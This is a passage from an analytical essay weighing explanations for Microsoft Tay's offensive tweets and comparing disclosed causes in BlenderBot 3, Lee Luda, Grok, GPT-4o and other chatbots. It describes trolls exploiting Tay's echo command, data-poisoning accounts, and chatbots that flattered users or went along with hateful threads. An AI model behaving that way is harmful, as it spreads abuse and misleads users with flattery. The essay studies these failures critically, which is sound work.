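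The research addressed a problem for any chatbot with a fixed character. A network trained on many people's conversations tends to contradict itself. In an example that Zhou and colleagues reproduce, one such network gives its age as 16 and then as 18 when the user rephrases the question. Li and colleagues represented each speaker with a list of numbers, which they trained along with the rest of the network and fed in at every word so that the replies would suit one speaker. XiaoIce's eventual neural generator resembles one of their models.

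Microsoft therefore knew how to build a neural Tay by March 2016, but it may not have done so. XiaoIce, its most successful chatbot, had 20 million active users in its third generation and didn't adopt the neural generator until August 2017. This makes a neural Tay less likely but doesn't rule it out, because an experimental chatbot from a research division might have used a new technique earlier than a product with millions of users to lose.

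### How far XiaoIce can stand in for Tay

Zhou and colleagues don't mention Tay in their account of XiaoIce. Their history first lists the United States as a launch region for XiaoIce's fourth generation, in August 2016, several months after Microsoft had withdrawn Tay. Either they didn't count Tay as a version of XiaoIce or they left it out, but the paper doesn't indicate which.

Some of the paper's figures also can't apply to Tay. XiaoIce had been collecting conversations for four years when 70% of its replies came from those conversations. Tay had no past conversations with the public when it launched, so its first replies must have come from pre-launch data, rules or a network trained in advance. It could only have collected lines from users over the following hours.

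XiaoIce's good behaviour isn't much of a guide to Tay's design either. Vanian (2016) pointed out that the Chinese authorities would probably shut down anyone who had offensive conversations with XiaoIce, so the language it drew on was mostly inoffensive, at least by their standards, whereas Tay drew on the language of Twitter. Two identical systems could behave very differently with such different data, so Tay's design needn't have been worse.

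But users weren't polite to every chatbot related to XiaoIce. Wu and colleagues' list of the 30 phrases that Rinna's users sent most often includes the Japanese for "die" in two spellings and several obscene words. So Microsoft had evidence before Tay's launch that many people would be abusive to a chatbot with the character of a teenage girl. Rinna and XiaoIce also got their replies from different sources, despite their shared origin. If Microsoft's Chinese and Japanese teams made different choices about reusing their users' conversations, its American team could have made yet another.

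### What Tay's tweets suggest about its design

Tay's own output is more direct evidence than the designs of related systems, though it is harder to interpret. The blogger Smerity found that one of Tay's witty replies was a copy of a tweet from a month earlier, and expected that most of its much-quoted replies were near-exact repeats too. Smerity guessed that Tay used a recurrent neural network that had stuck too closely to its training data, but admitted that this was speculation. Smerity also argued that Tay might not have learned anything from its users while it was running.

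A copied tweet fits a retrieval system at least as well as a neural network. A retrieval system returns stored lines by design, even those that occur only once in its data, whereas a neural network is much more likely to memorise text that is repeated. The copy therefore suggests retrieval if the original tweet appeared only once, but fits either explanation if it was a popular joke. Smerity's post shows only one such pair of tweets, which is not enough to establish how Tay produced its other tweets.

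Tay's contradictory remarks about feminism don't help decide between the two designs. A neural network without a fixed persona contradicts itself, as Li and colleagues showed, and so does a system that takes one reply from a feminist's tweet and the next from an opponent's.

The answer about Ricky Gervais is harder to explain by retrieval alone. It names the person in the user's question and combines him with Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism in a sentence that makes no sense. A search could return this sentence only if somebody had already written it. Thomas thought it looked generated, and suggested that a question about whether Gervais was a Christian might have produced the same structure with Jesus in place of Hitler. Such a substitution would also fit a stored pattern with gaps for names.

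Hammond, judging from outside, suggested another possible design in MIT Technology Review, in which Tay cut up and recombined its users' words. Simple programs have done something similar for decades. Smerity's post describes Mark V. Shaney, a program that posted on internet forums in 1984. It chose each word according to how often that word had followed the previous few in its source text. Its sentences mixed fragments from different people, and many readers thought Mark V. Shaney was a strange man.

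Such a program could have joined a fragment about Gervais to one about Hitler, and so could a generator like Rinna's. So even if nobody had written Tay's sentence about Gervais before, that would not show that a neural network composed it.

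## Which explanation of Tay's offensive tweets does the evidence support?

Commentators in 2016 offered three main explanations of Tay's offensive tweets. Many thought that Tay had learned from its users during its day online. Others blamed the echo command, "repeat after me", and a few blamed the data from which Microsoft had built Tay before the launch. A fourth possibility is that some replies were offensive only because of what the user had asked. Different tweets can have different causes, so several of these explanations may be right. The echo command has by far the best evidence, but it can't account for every tweet. There is little direct evidence for learning, although it is the most popular explanation.

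### Did Tay learn from its users that day?

According to *Tay AI Chatbot*, a copy of Wikipedia's article, the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy found Tay's behaviour understandable because the bot was mimicking deliberately offensive users and Microsoft hadn't given it any understanding of what was inappropriate. He compared Tay to IBM's Watson, a question-answering system that began to swear after reading the slang website Urban Dictionary. But Watson didn't pick up its swearing from people who were talking to it, so the comparison fits the theory about pre-launch data better than his own theory that Tay was mimicking users.

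There are good reasons to take learning seriously as an explanation. Microsoft's first statement described Tay as learning, and the company presumably knew how its own bot worked. Retraining experiments have since shown that abusive users can make a chatbot abusive. Russell Thomas's blog, Exploring Possibility Space, also quotes a developer whose chatbot turned "casually racist" a day or two after its release. The developer read the logs and traced the change to one vitriolic user. Months later the bot had improved but still made the occasional racist remark. The anecdote is pseudonymous and comes from an online forum, but the developer had logs of the kind that outsiders lack for Tay.

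Tay also seemed to get worse as the day went on. In *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues*, Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues (2020) reproduce four tweets that run from "humans are super cool" to praise for Hitler. They write that Tay went from the first tweet to "I just hate everybody" in minutes, but the times in their table are more than 12 hours apart.

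Those times can't be American ones, because the last is 11:45 am on 24 March, and Tay was offline before then in every US time zone. The first and last tweets are 15 hours and 13 minutes apart, and Tay posted for only about 16 hours and 6 minutes, so the first must date from Tay's first 53 minutes. If all four times come from the same clock, it was 12 hours ahead of US Eastern time, as no other whole number of hours fits. That would put the friendly tweet at 8:32 am Eastern and the three hostile ones at 8:59 pm, 11:41 pm and 11:45 pm. Instructions for the echo command had probably appeared on 4chan's /pol/ board at about 7:55 pm. The sequence is therefore equally consistent with Tay gradually learning to hate and with trolls starting to dictate hateful tweets to it that evening.

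A better sign of learning would be a phrase that one user taught Tay and Tay then used with someone who hadn't mentioned it. Some writers simply stated that Tay worked this way. Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) said Microsoft had programmed Tay to edit people's responses into new thoughts and sentences. In MIT Technology Review, the computer scientist Kristian Hammond wrote that the system put users' text into its personal replies and tweets. He gave no source, and Fortune (2016) had reported at launch that Microsoft hadn't specified which AI technologies it used.

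One of the clearest changes in Tay's answers was the opposite of what the trolls were trying to teach it. When asked whether it supported Gamergate, Tay first answered "i think i do", but it later told people that Gamergate "sux".

#### The claim that Thomas withdrew

Thomas at first combined the two leading explanations by treating the echo command as a way of teaching Tay. In his original post on Exploring Possibility Space, he claimed that dictated text entered Tay's language system, where its words became "reusable and remixable" in later conversations. The more the trolls used those words, he wrote, the more Tay's continuous learning reinforced them.

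At 5:25 pm Pacific time the same day, he added that he thought this paragraph was wrong. He had searched for later tweets that reused dictated text and found none. It appeared that Tay repeated a text only when given the command, and that trolls then spread the result through retweets and screenshots.

His search makes frequent reuse unlikely, but it can't rule out rare cases. He didn't report how many tweets he read, and Microsoft had already deleted most of them. Suppose that one in 1,000 of Tay's tweets, or about 96, reused a troll's words. Someone who read 500 tweets at random would have a 61% chance of finding no examples (0.999 to the power of 500). Searching for particular phrases is more efficient than reading at random, but it misses phrases that Tay reworded.

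Thomas had no access to Tay's code, test results or development procedures, and he described his claims as extrapolations from the evidence and from his own experience with software. He wrote that he might be wrong and hoped somebody would produce contrary evidence if so. He accepted that persistent trolling can corrupt a social chatbot, but he doubted that it was the main cause of Tay's worst tweets.

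Four years later, Rivas and colleagues made much the same claim that Thomas had withdrawn. They wrote, without citing a source, that Tay would "learn" a dictated phrase and add it to its vocabulary.

### How much does the echo command explain?

Davi Ottenheimer argued on flyingpenguin that trolls had used a backdoor and had taught Tay nothing. He compared Tay to a shop's payment terminal that still accepts test cards, so anyone who gets hold of one can pay with it. IFLScience similarly wrote that Tay had parroted whatever followed the command, rather than reading and believing racist texts.

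For many tweets, the evidence is very direct because the thread contains the command, the user's text and Tay's copy of it. Ottenheimer noticed that trolls hadn't deleted their side of the exchange. Tay wouldn't have posted the text if the user hadn't supplied it, and it could have copied the text without any change to its weights or to a database.

Ottenheimer went too far when he extended this to nearly all of Tay's offensive tweets. He wrote that "any objectionable statement" began with the command, then a few lines later that dictation was "almost always" the cause. He also quoted The Verge as having reached the same conclusion, but his quotation ended before its report that some of Tay's weirder remarks had come unprompted. One of these was the answer that linked the comedian Ricky Gervais to Hitler. Ottenheimer dismissed it as an illogical sequence that the *Guardian* had stretched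 to find, but the thread that Thomas recovered from Google's cache contains no command, which is enough to refute "any", though not "almost always".

In *Microsoft apologizes for ‘offensive and hurtful tweets’ from its AI bot*, Statt pointed out at the time that Peter Lee's apology didn't explain in detail which flaw the trolls had exploited. Thomas thought poor quality control had let a hidden feature through to the public version.

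#### Did Microsoft build the command in?

Thomas, Ottenheimer and IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) all treat the echo command as something Microsoft built into Tay. *Tay AI Chatbot* describes the command's origin as not publicly known. The alternative is that Tay learned from its data or its users to obey the command.

Thomas argued that the command was probably a separate rule, because it doesn't fit the rest of Tay's behaviour and the AI needed for chatting doesn't also work well for obeying orders. He guessed that engineers had used it during development to feed Tay text and see how it responded, or had added it before the main language system worked. The old ALICE rules that he later offered as evidence don't match Tay's behaviour very well.

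The way the command worked is better evidence. Tay first replied that it would do its best, then waited for the user's next message and posted it word for word. A system that only looks up stored replies can't do this, because the text to repeat was often new. A neural network would have had to copy whatever names and misspellings the user typed. Today's chatbots do this easily, but their design is newer than Tay. A programmer could have produced the whole exchange with a few lines of code, so a built-in rule is by far the most likely explanation.

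A thread from Tay's first hours could test whether Tay learned the command from the evening's trolls. If the command already worked at 9 am, Tay can't have learned it from them. If somebody tried it that morning without success, Tay must have changed during the day, either because it learned or because staff updated it. Thomas dates the command's discovery to about 7:50 pm Eastern and mentions no earlier attempt.

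A dictated insult came from the user's message whether Tay learned the command or Microsoft built it in. The distinction matters more for assigning blame, because a built-in command that Microsoft's engineers forgot about would be their mistake, not something the trolls taught Tay.

### Was the pre-launch data already toxic?

The machine-learning blogger Smerity called Tay "toxic before human contact". On this view, many of the worst tweets were copies or near-copies of older text in Tay's data, and the bot might have posted them even if every user had been polite.

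The number of tweets makes this plausible. Smerity pointed out that a bot posting more than 96,000 times in a day has little or no human oversight, and that people were almost certain to find any insulting replies it could produce. If one reply in 1,000 was offensive, Tay would have posted about 96 offensive tweets before it went offline, enough for plenty of screenshots even if no user had taught it anything.

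A chatbot can give disturbing answers even when its users say nothing disturbing, as one from Google had done before Tay. Its developers, Vinyals and Le, trained a recurrent neural network on film and television subtitles. When somebody asked it what was immoral, it answered, "the fact that you have a child". Smerity argued that such answers were essentially random film quotes, though the press treated them as the machine's opinions.

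Smerity's evidence about Tay itself is weaker. The one copied tweet in the post is an example of Tay being witty, so it shows that Tay reused old text but not that the old text was toxic. Smerity expected that the offensive replies were copies too, but did not show it. Smerity also suggested that Microsoft should at least have removed anything that discussed Hitler from the data.

Some of Tay's remarks look like things people were already posting. The contradictory remarks about feminism that The Verge found resemble the mix of opinions on Twitter. One of Tay's insults about Caitlyn Jenner was a complaint that she had won "woman of the year", an honour *Glamour* magazine had given her in late 2015. A sentence like that could easily have been in a collection of tweets from the months before Tay's launch, but a troll could also have typed it in March 2016.

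Popular Science's *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* reported that Tay had generated some of its most offensive tweets itself, and inferred that the chatbot had "obviously learned those words" from data. That may be right, but it leaves open whether the data came from before or after the launch.

This is the only one of the four explanations that outsiders could still test. They could search Twitter posts from before 23 March 2016 for Tay's offensive sentences. An exact match for something as odd as the Gervais answer would be strong evidence that the sentence came from the pre-launch data. Finding no match would be much weaker evidence against this explanation, because the original author might have deleted the post, or Tay might have combined several sources.

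### Did the question make the reply offensive?

The fourth explanation is an interpretation of the published exchanges, and no log confirms it. A chatbot with a stock of vague or agreeable replies will sometimes give one in answer to a terrible question, and the reply then expresses an opinion that is in neither the bot's data nor its program.

The clearest case is "swag alert", the caption that Tay posted over a user's picture of Hitler. Some written replies may also have become offensive because of what they were answering. "It was made up" is an offensive answer to a question about the Holocaust but a reasonable one to a question about an urban legend. "I think i do" could follow almost any question that begins with "do you". Exploring Possibility Space quotes a passage from *Wired* that describes Tay as "agreeing" that 9/11 was probably an inside job. If that description is accurate,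 somebody had already suggested the idea to Tay.

The way people shared Tay's tweets would have exaggerated how readily it agreed with hateful suggestions. Suppose trolls put 1,000 such suggestions to a bot that agrees 30% of the time and otherwise changes the subject. They get 300 endorsements to share and have little reason to share the 700 evasions, so the public sees a bot that seems to agree with everything hateful. BuzzFeed News did report a refusal by Tay, but in an account of how the same user got round it.

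To find out whether somebody had taught Tay an opinion about the Holocaust, one would check its logs for answers to similar questions about harmless subjects. If Tay also answered "it was made up" when asked about Bigfoot and the moon landing, the Holocaust answer was probably a stock reply. If it gave that answer only about the Holocaust, somebody had probably written or taught it for that subject.

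This explanation doesn't account for long tweets that are offensive by themselves. The tweet that began "Bush did 9/11" went on to praise Hitler and Donald Trump, which is too specific for a stock reply. In the Gervais exchange, the user mentioned the comedian and atheism, but not Hitler.

### Comparing the explanations

| Tweets | Learning that day | Echo command | Pre-launch data | Effect of the question |
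|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text after a visible "repeat after me" | Not needed | Established | Not needed | No |
| "Swag alert" on a picture of Hitler | Unlikely | No | Possible source of the phrase | Very likely |
| "It was made up" (the Holocaust) | Possible | No command in the screenshot | Possible | Likely |
| Ricky Gervais | Possible | Ruled out | Somewhat likelier than learning | Only in part |
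| Contradictory remarks about Jenner | Possible | No, according to The Verge | Likely | Possible |
| "Bush did 9/11" and the insult to Zoe Quinn | Possible | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |

Learning is a possible explanation in most rows because hardly any evidence would count against it. A bot that absorbs whatever people tell it could have picked up any sentence from somebody. Preferring learning to the other explanations would require a tweet that they can't explain, and nobody has produced one. Tay may still have learned from its users, but the known tweets would look much the same if it hadn't.

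### How "poisoned by its users" became the standard account

Security researchers nevertheless adopted Tay as a standard example of data poisoning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, uses Tay to argue that poisoning is a danger in the real world as well as in the laboratory, citing only a *Wired* article from February 2017. Its next example is an allegation that the antivirus company Kaspersky had poisoned its competitors' products. The survey notes that Kaspersky denied this, but expresses no doubt about Tay. By the survey's own definition, poisoning works through the training data, so a dictated tweet counts only if Tay then trained on it, which nobody has shown.

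MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, gives the most detailed version in *ATLAS* (2020), its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Case AML.CS0009, "Tay Poisoning", describes the attack in four steps: (1) users reached Tay through Twitter; (2) they exploited its use of their messages as training data; (3) they skewed this data with the echo command; and (4) Tay internalised the language and repeated it unprompted to innocent users. The last two steps are essentially the claim that Thomas made and then withdrew.

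The entry's four references provide less support than a reader might expect. One is Lee's blog post, which doesn't say that Tay trained on its users' tweets during those 16 hours. Two are databases of AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The fourth is the IEEE Spectrum article, which one of those databases also reproduces, so the entry in effect cites it twice.

The disputed claim in the ATLAS entry probably comes from the IEEE Spectrum article. The article reported that Tay "internalized" some of the trolls' language and repeated it "unprompted", and gave the example of a user who "innocently" asked about Ricky Gervais. The ATLAS entry makes the same point using "internalization", "unpromptedly" and "innocent users", and this much shared wording is unlikely to be a coincidence.

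If so, the catalogue's account of what Tay learned depends largely on one tweet. IEEE Spectrum took the Gervais answer as something the trolls had taught Tay. Thomas thought the same tweet was a fairly typical computer-generated sentence that drew on a large body of text. Neither had evidence of where the sentence came from. To support IEEE Spectrum's reading, one would want at least an earlier message in which somebody told Tay about Hitler and atheism.

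#### Did Microsoft report the case?

The ATLAS entry lists Microsoft as the case's reporter. If Microsoft's engineers supplied the account, it would be the best published evidence for learning, because they would know whether Tay trained on its users' messages. This is plausible, as Microsoft helped build the catalogue and worked with MITRE to extend it to generative AI (MITRE, 2023).

An early list of cases makes this less likely. The *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, from which ATLAS developed, contains 11 cases, and all but Tay's have a line stating who reported them. Two of the other ten are Microsoft's attacks on its own products, with Microsoft named as the reporter. So the company's staff were contributing cases under its name, but the page doesn't credit them with this one. For Tay it lists only Lee's post and the IEEE Spectrum article. It already claimed that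 users had poisoned Tay's training data, but didn't mention the echo command.

"Reporter" may also just mean the organisation that made an incident public. In another ATLAS case, attackers planted malicious software among the components of PyTorch, a machine-learning toolkit. That entry lists PyTorch as the reporter and cites PyTorch's public statement. Microsoft could likewise be the reporter of the Tay case because Lee wrote a blog post about it. This seems the better reading, since the Tay entry contains no detail about the bot's training that only an insider could have known.

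#### A few newspaper articles

Some later works also trace back to the first days' news coverage. Tallam (2025), in *Decoding the Black Box*, writes that malicious users exploited weaknesses in Tay's "learning algorithm", and cites only a 2016 article by Hern, who covered technology for the *Guardian*. According to the *Guardian* report that Thomas quoted, Tay was in most cases only repeating users' statements, but "the nature of AI means that it learns from those interactions". The repetition was observed in Tay, but the statement about learning is a generalisation about AI that later writers have repeated as though somebody had observed it in Tay.

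Cheruvu, Weeks and colleagues attributed Tay's behaviour to learning from conversations, citing the *Guardian* and the *New York Times*. Thomas described the *Times* article as a summary of reports by the *Guardian* and Business Insider. If he was right, the *Times* article is not an independent source, and citing it adds very little.

The account has since reached students and governments. eCampusOntario's *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?*, a chapter in a university textbook, opens its examples with Tay and says that malicious users manipulated the bot's learning process. Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, places Tay first among four real-world cases. The case is meant to show how "real-time interaction with users can rapidly redirect model behavior".

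Hershkovitz defines data poisoning more broadly than Biggio and Roli do, to include manipulating the sources a system retrieves text from. If Tay saved trolls' lines and later posted them to other people, that would count as poisoning under this definition even if Tay's weights never changed. The echo command alone wouldn't count, because it stores nothing for Tay to use later.

### What is established and what is missing

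| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Users dictated many of the worst tweets | Established | Threads that contain the command, the user's text and Tay's copy |
| The echo command doesn't explain every offensive tweet | Established | The cached Gervais thread |
| Microsoft built the echo command into Tay | Supported | Tay waited for the next message and copied it exactly |
| Some stock replies became offensive because of the user's message | Supported | "Swag alert", and vague replies such as "i think i do" |
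| Some offensive tweets came from pre-launch data | Weakly supported | One copied tweet, which wasn't offensive, and Tay's contradictory opinions |
| Tay repeated some users' words to other users | Unknown | Thomas found no examples, but his search was limited |
| Users' messages changed Tay's weights before the shutdown | Unknown | Microsoft described Tay as learning but never explained how |
| How many offensive tweets each cause accounts for | Unknown | No complete archive or count |

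Microsoft's records could resolve most of this. Complete logs would contain the message before each tweet, so researchers could count the dictated tweets and check whether a troll's phrase later turned up in replies to strangers. The code would show whether the echo command was a rule and whether Tay saved users' lines as possible replies. Researchers could also search a copy of the pre-launch data for the Gervais sentence. CIO reported a one-year limit on storage, so the logs may no longer exist.

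Tay's update schedule would be the simplest record to check. If Microsoft planned to retrain the bot every night or every week, it probably went offline before its first update, so users could not have changed the weights that produced its tweets during those 16 hours. An engineer who worked on Tay might still remember the schedule.

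## What caused similar behaviour in chatbots whose makers disclosed more?

The update schedule for a later chatbot, Meta's BlenderBot 3, is public, and it rules out the usual explanation for Tay, at least for BlenderBot 3's first offensive replies. Companies or regulators have explained several other cases in which a chatbot became abusive, flattering or strange, and the causes they gave vary widely.

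### BlenderBot 3 was offensive before Meta retrained it

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022 and said the bot would improve through conversations with the public. Within days, Fortune (2022) described a screenshot in which the bot appeared to call Jews "overrepresented among America's super rich". According to Information Age, the bot also said Donald Trump was still president.

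Trolls can't have taught the bot these things by changing its weights, though anyone who remembered Tay might have concluded that trolls were already responsible. Shuster, Xu and colleagues explained in a footnote to the title of their paper, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), that Meta would train the bot in large batches and that "the model is not updated online". Three days after the launch, Meta's Joelle Pineau wrote in a note on Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) that the company had collected 70,000 conversations and would use them to improve the bot. BlenderBot 3x, a version trained on the demo's conversations, appeared in June 2023.

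Users could still have influenced a reply through its context, which sometimes included notes about the user or text from a web search. Offensive material could also have come from the training text, which included Reddit discussions. Meta had fine-tuned the bot on conversations from players of an online text-adventure game, so some users' words had affected its weights, but those people had used an earlier system.

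Meta measured how often its chatbot gave offensive replies in different kinds of conversation, but didn't trace individual replies to their causes. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, divided 227,637 conversations into standard and adversarial ones. They counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. Crowdworkers reviewed a sample and judged 0.59% of the bot's messages inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones. Applied to all the bot's messages, these rates give roughly 11,600 inappropriate messages in standard conversations and 19,200 in adversarial ones.

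Xu and colleagues concluded that most of the unsafe messages came from conversations in which users goaded the bot or were abusive. About 62% came from adversarial conversations, which supports this conclusion, but the grouping is partly circular if the classifier's flags on the bot's own messages counted towards the 5%. The bot also copied abuse much less than one might expect. In the adversarial group, 23% of users' messages were inappropriate, almost ten times the bot's rate. This was partly because a filter made the bot change the subject when it detected something unsafe.

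Xu and colleagues later trained a smaller version of the bot on everything these users had written, and the share of its replies that an automatic judge rated as good fell from about 83% to 79%. When they instead had the judge label the bot's own past replies, then trained the bot to imitate the good ones and avoid the bad ones, the share rose to 90.4%. A second round raised it to 94.5%. These gains are probably inflated, because the same judge chose the training examples and scored the results. The experiment measured general quality, so the fall to 79% doesn't show that the bot had become abusive.

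Outsiders can check more about BlenderBot 3 than about any other chatbot discussed here. Meta released the code and the weights, with the largest model available to researchers on request, and Xu and colleagues published more than six million messages from the demo. A researcher could therefore compare the chatbot's replies with and without a user's earlier messages, which is impossible for Tay. The result wouldn't be exact for replies that relied on a web search, because the search results will have changed.

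### Lee Luda sent strangers' private messages

The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda, or Iruda, had the persona of a 20-year-old student and attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in under a month. In early January 2021, users complained of racist, homophobic and ableist replies. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission investigated and in April fined the developer, ScatterLab, 103.3 million won (about $92,900).

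According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, a summary of the decision, ScatterLab had collected private KakaoTalk messages through two of its other apps, Text At and Science of Love. It trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion of these messages, from 600,000 people. It also put 100 million messages written by women in their twenties into a response database, and programmed Luda to reply with one of them. Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* describes the database in the same way.

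Luda therefore replied with real people's sentences, which it retrieved from storage. The trained model presumably chose among them, much as XiaoIce's ranker did. Neither account mentions a network that wrote new replies, although a summary of a privacy case might leave that out.

Luda repeated messages that users of ScatterLab's other apps had written to friends and partners, so their words could reach a stranger without anyone trolling Luda. Like Tay's "swag alert", a harmless stored message such as "I can't stand them", written about pigeons, could become hateful when used to answer a question about a minority.

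The commission was investigating the use of personal data, and neither account suggests that it traced any offensive reply to a stored message. Its findings establish where Luda's replies came from in general, but not how many of the offensive ones were already offensive in the original conversation and how many became offensive because of the question they answered. The findings are more credible than a press statement because they come from an official investigation and not from the company alone.

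The public can't search the response database, but a small sample of the messages became public when ScatterLab posted AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub along with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages that revealed names, places and relationships. The commission counted this as a further violation.

### Grok followed instructions that xAI had added by mistake

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on X, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), that an update at about 11 pm Pacific time the night before had added outdated instructions to the text Grok received. The update changed software upstream of the language model, so the model's weights stayed the same. xAI disabled the bot after 16 hours, about as long as Tay had lasted.

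xAI blamed three of the instructions in particular. They told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and be engaging. When a thread contained hateful posts, xAI said, these lines made Grok go along with them instead of refusing. Musk had described the problem more simply, as Grok being too compliant with its users.

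On this account, Grok copied users whose posts were in its context because the company's instructions encouraged it to. Removing either the instructions or the posts would have changed such a reply. xAI said it identified the three lines through "ablations", which means removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour changed. That is the right experiment, but the statement gave no results, so outsiders can't judge how much each line mattered.

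#### Replies without a hateful thread

Ha (2025) reports in *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist & antisemitic posts* that the historian Angus Johnston called xAI's explanation "easily falsified". According to KnowTechie's *Grok and xAI apologize for “horrific behavior”*, Johnston objected that Grok had started the hateful content itself in some threads. Engadget also reported unprompted Nazi references.

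Such replies refute the idea that Grok only echoed extremists, but not xAI's other claim that the instructions had made Grok set aside its values to be engaging. An instruction to offend people can work in a polite thread too. However, that instruction contains nothing about Hitler or Jews, so some of the content must have come from elsewhere, most likely from the model's training or from posts outside the thread.

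Besides the faulty update, xAI had made another recent change. Over the weekend of 4 July, it told Grok in its public instructions not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). This line wasn't among the three that xAI blamed. The New York Times tested how Grok's answers to political questions changed as xAI revised its instructions, and found that the changes up to 11 July had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, The Decoder reports. This is independent evidence that xAI's instructions could shift Grok's politics, although becoming more conservative is very different from praising Hitler.

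#### What the published instructions left out

xAI was unusually open about its instructions. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that it regularly published Grok's full system prompt, whereas OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems. In July, however, this openness didn't help. The instruction about offending people, which Gruber (2025) quotes from xAI's explanation, had not appeared in the published prompts, so outsiders who read them before the incident would have missed it. The most expensive version, Grok 4 Heavy, also blocked requests for its prompt, according to Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*.

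A few days later, Grok 4 gave its surname as "MechaHitler" for a different reason. Willison quotes xAI's explanation that the model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself MechaHitler. The posts of 8 July had become source material for the search, which led the model to repeat the name without the outdated instructions.

### GPT-4o flattered people after a change in training

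In late April 2025, ChatGPT began to flatter its users excessively, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI gave two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison found this "relatively thin" and was much happier with the second. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described several changes that had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

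A new signal can have this effect while the old one stays the same. Suppose, for example, that the model can either correct a user's mistake or praise the user's insight, and each reward signal scores both replies.

| Reply | Main signal | User ratings | Combined, with ratings at 20% | Combined, with ratings at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Praise | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

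The main signal scores the correction higher than praise in every case. Once ratings make up more than a third of the total, praise gets the higher overall reward, so training makes praise more likely. OpenAI hasn't published the weighting it used.

Users influenced the chatbot through ratings, so "mimicry" is the wrong word. OpenAI wrote that ratings had "likely" amplified the shift and called its explanation an early assessment. It had seen stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that they did so broadly.

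OpenAI's own tests hadn't revealed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, though ratings from people who enjoy agreement are a weak check for excessive agreement. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the release process had no test specifically for sycophancy, and the company decided to go ahead.

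Outsiders could see that the behaviour became worse with the update, which is decent evidence that something in the update was responsible. They couldn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes, because that would require retraining the model without each change in turn. OpenAI didn't report doing this experiment either.

### Goblins and an angry mother in 2026

In the best-documented case of 2026, which was harmless, OpenAI's models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, and rose further with GPT-5.4.

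The mentions of goblins were too unevenly distributed for an internet fashion or a joke among users to explain them. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions for Nerdy asked for playful language, but that didn't explain why the habit was growing.

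OpenAI then examined the reward signal it had used to train this personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the signal tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same problem that didn't. During training, mentions also increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks some of the model's answers that mentioned goblins then became training examples for later models, which strengthened the behaviour. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

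The audit is good evidence that OpenAI had accidentally rewarded mentions of goblins. The evidence that this reward caused the wider habit is weaker, because OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with a model trained without the reward. Outsiders could count mentions of goblins, but they had no access to the rewards or to traffic sorted by personality. OpenAI did give users of its coding tool Codex a command that removes an instruction against mentioning goblins, so they could test that instruction's effect themselves.

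A less thoroughly documented case shows how easily people can mistake a hand-written rule for a language model's invention. In February 2026, customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths complained about its assistant, Olive. When one user gave a date of birth, Olive remarked that its mother was born in the same year, according to RNZ (2026). Others reported that Olive talked about its mother's angry voice. The AI Incident Database's *Woolworths Group* recorded that the behaviour reportedly followed an upgrade to Google's Gemini, which suggests that a language model invented the family.

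In a statement quoted in Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats*, Woolworths said that a member of staff had written several replies about birthdays years earlier, and that it had now removed them. An analysis from the University of Sydney (2026) suggests that an old decision tree recognised the birth date and supplied a matching line, although Olive now runs on a large language model. The lines therefore came from staff rather than from the model or customers, though the upgrade may have changed how often customers saw them.

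Woolworths didn't publish the script or explain exactly how it was triggered, so this explanation rests on a brief statement. Still, the company had little reason to make up an embarrassing story about an employee.

### Diagnosing a cause from outputs

The table compares a plausible first guess about each case with the cause that the available disclosures support.

| Case | Plausible first guess | Disclosed cause | Information that separates them |
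|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | Trolls had retrained it | Not the demo users' effect on the weights; context, web search or earlier training remain possible | The training schedule |
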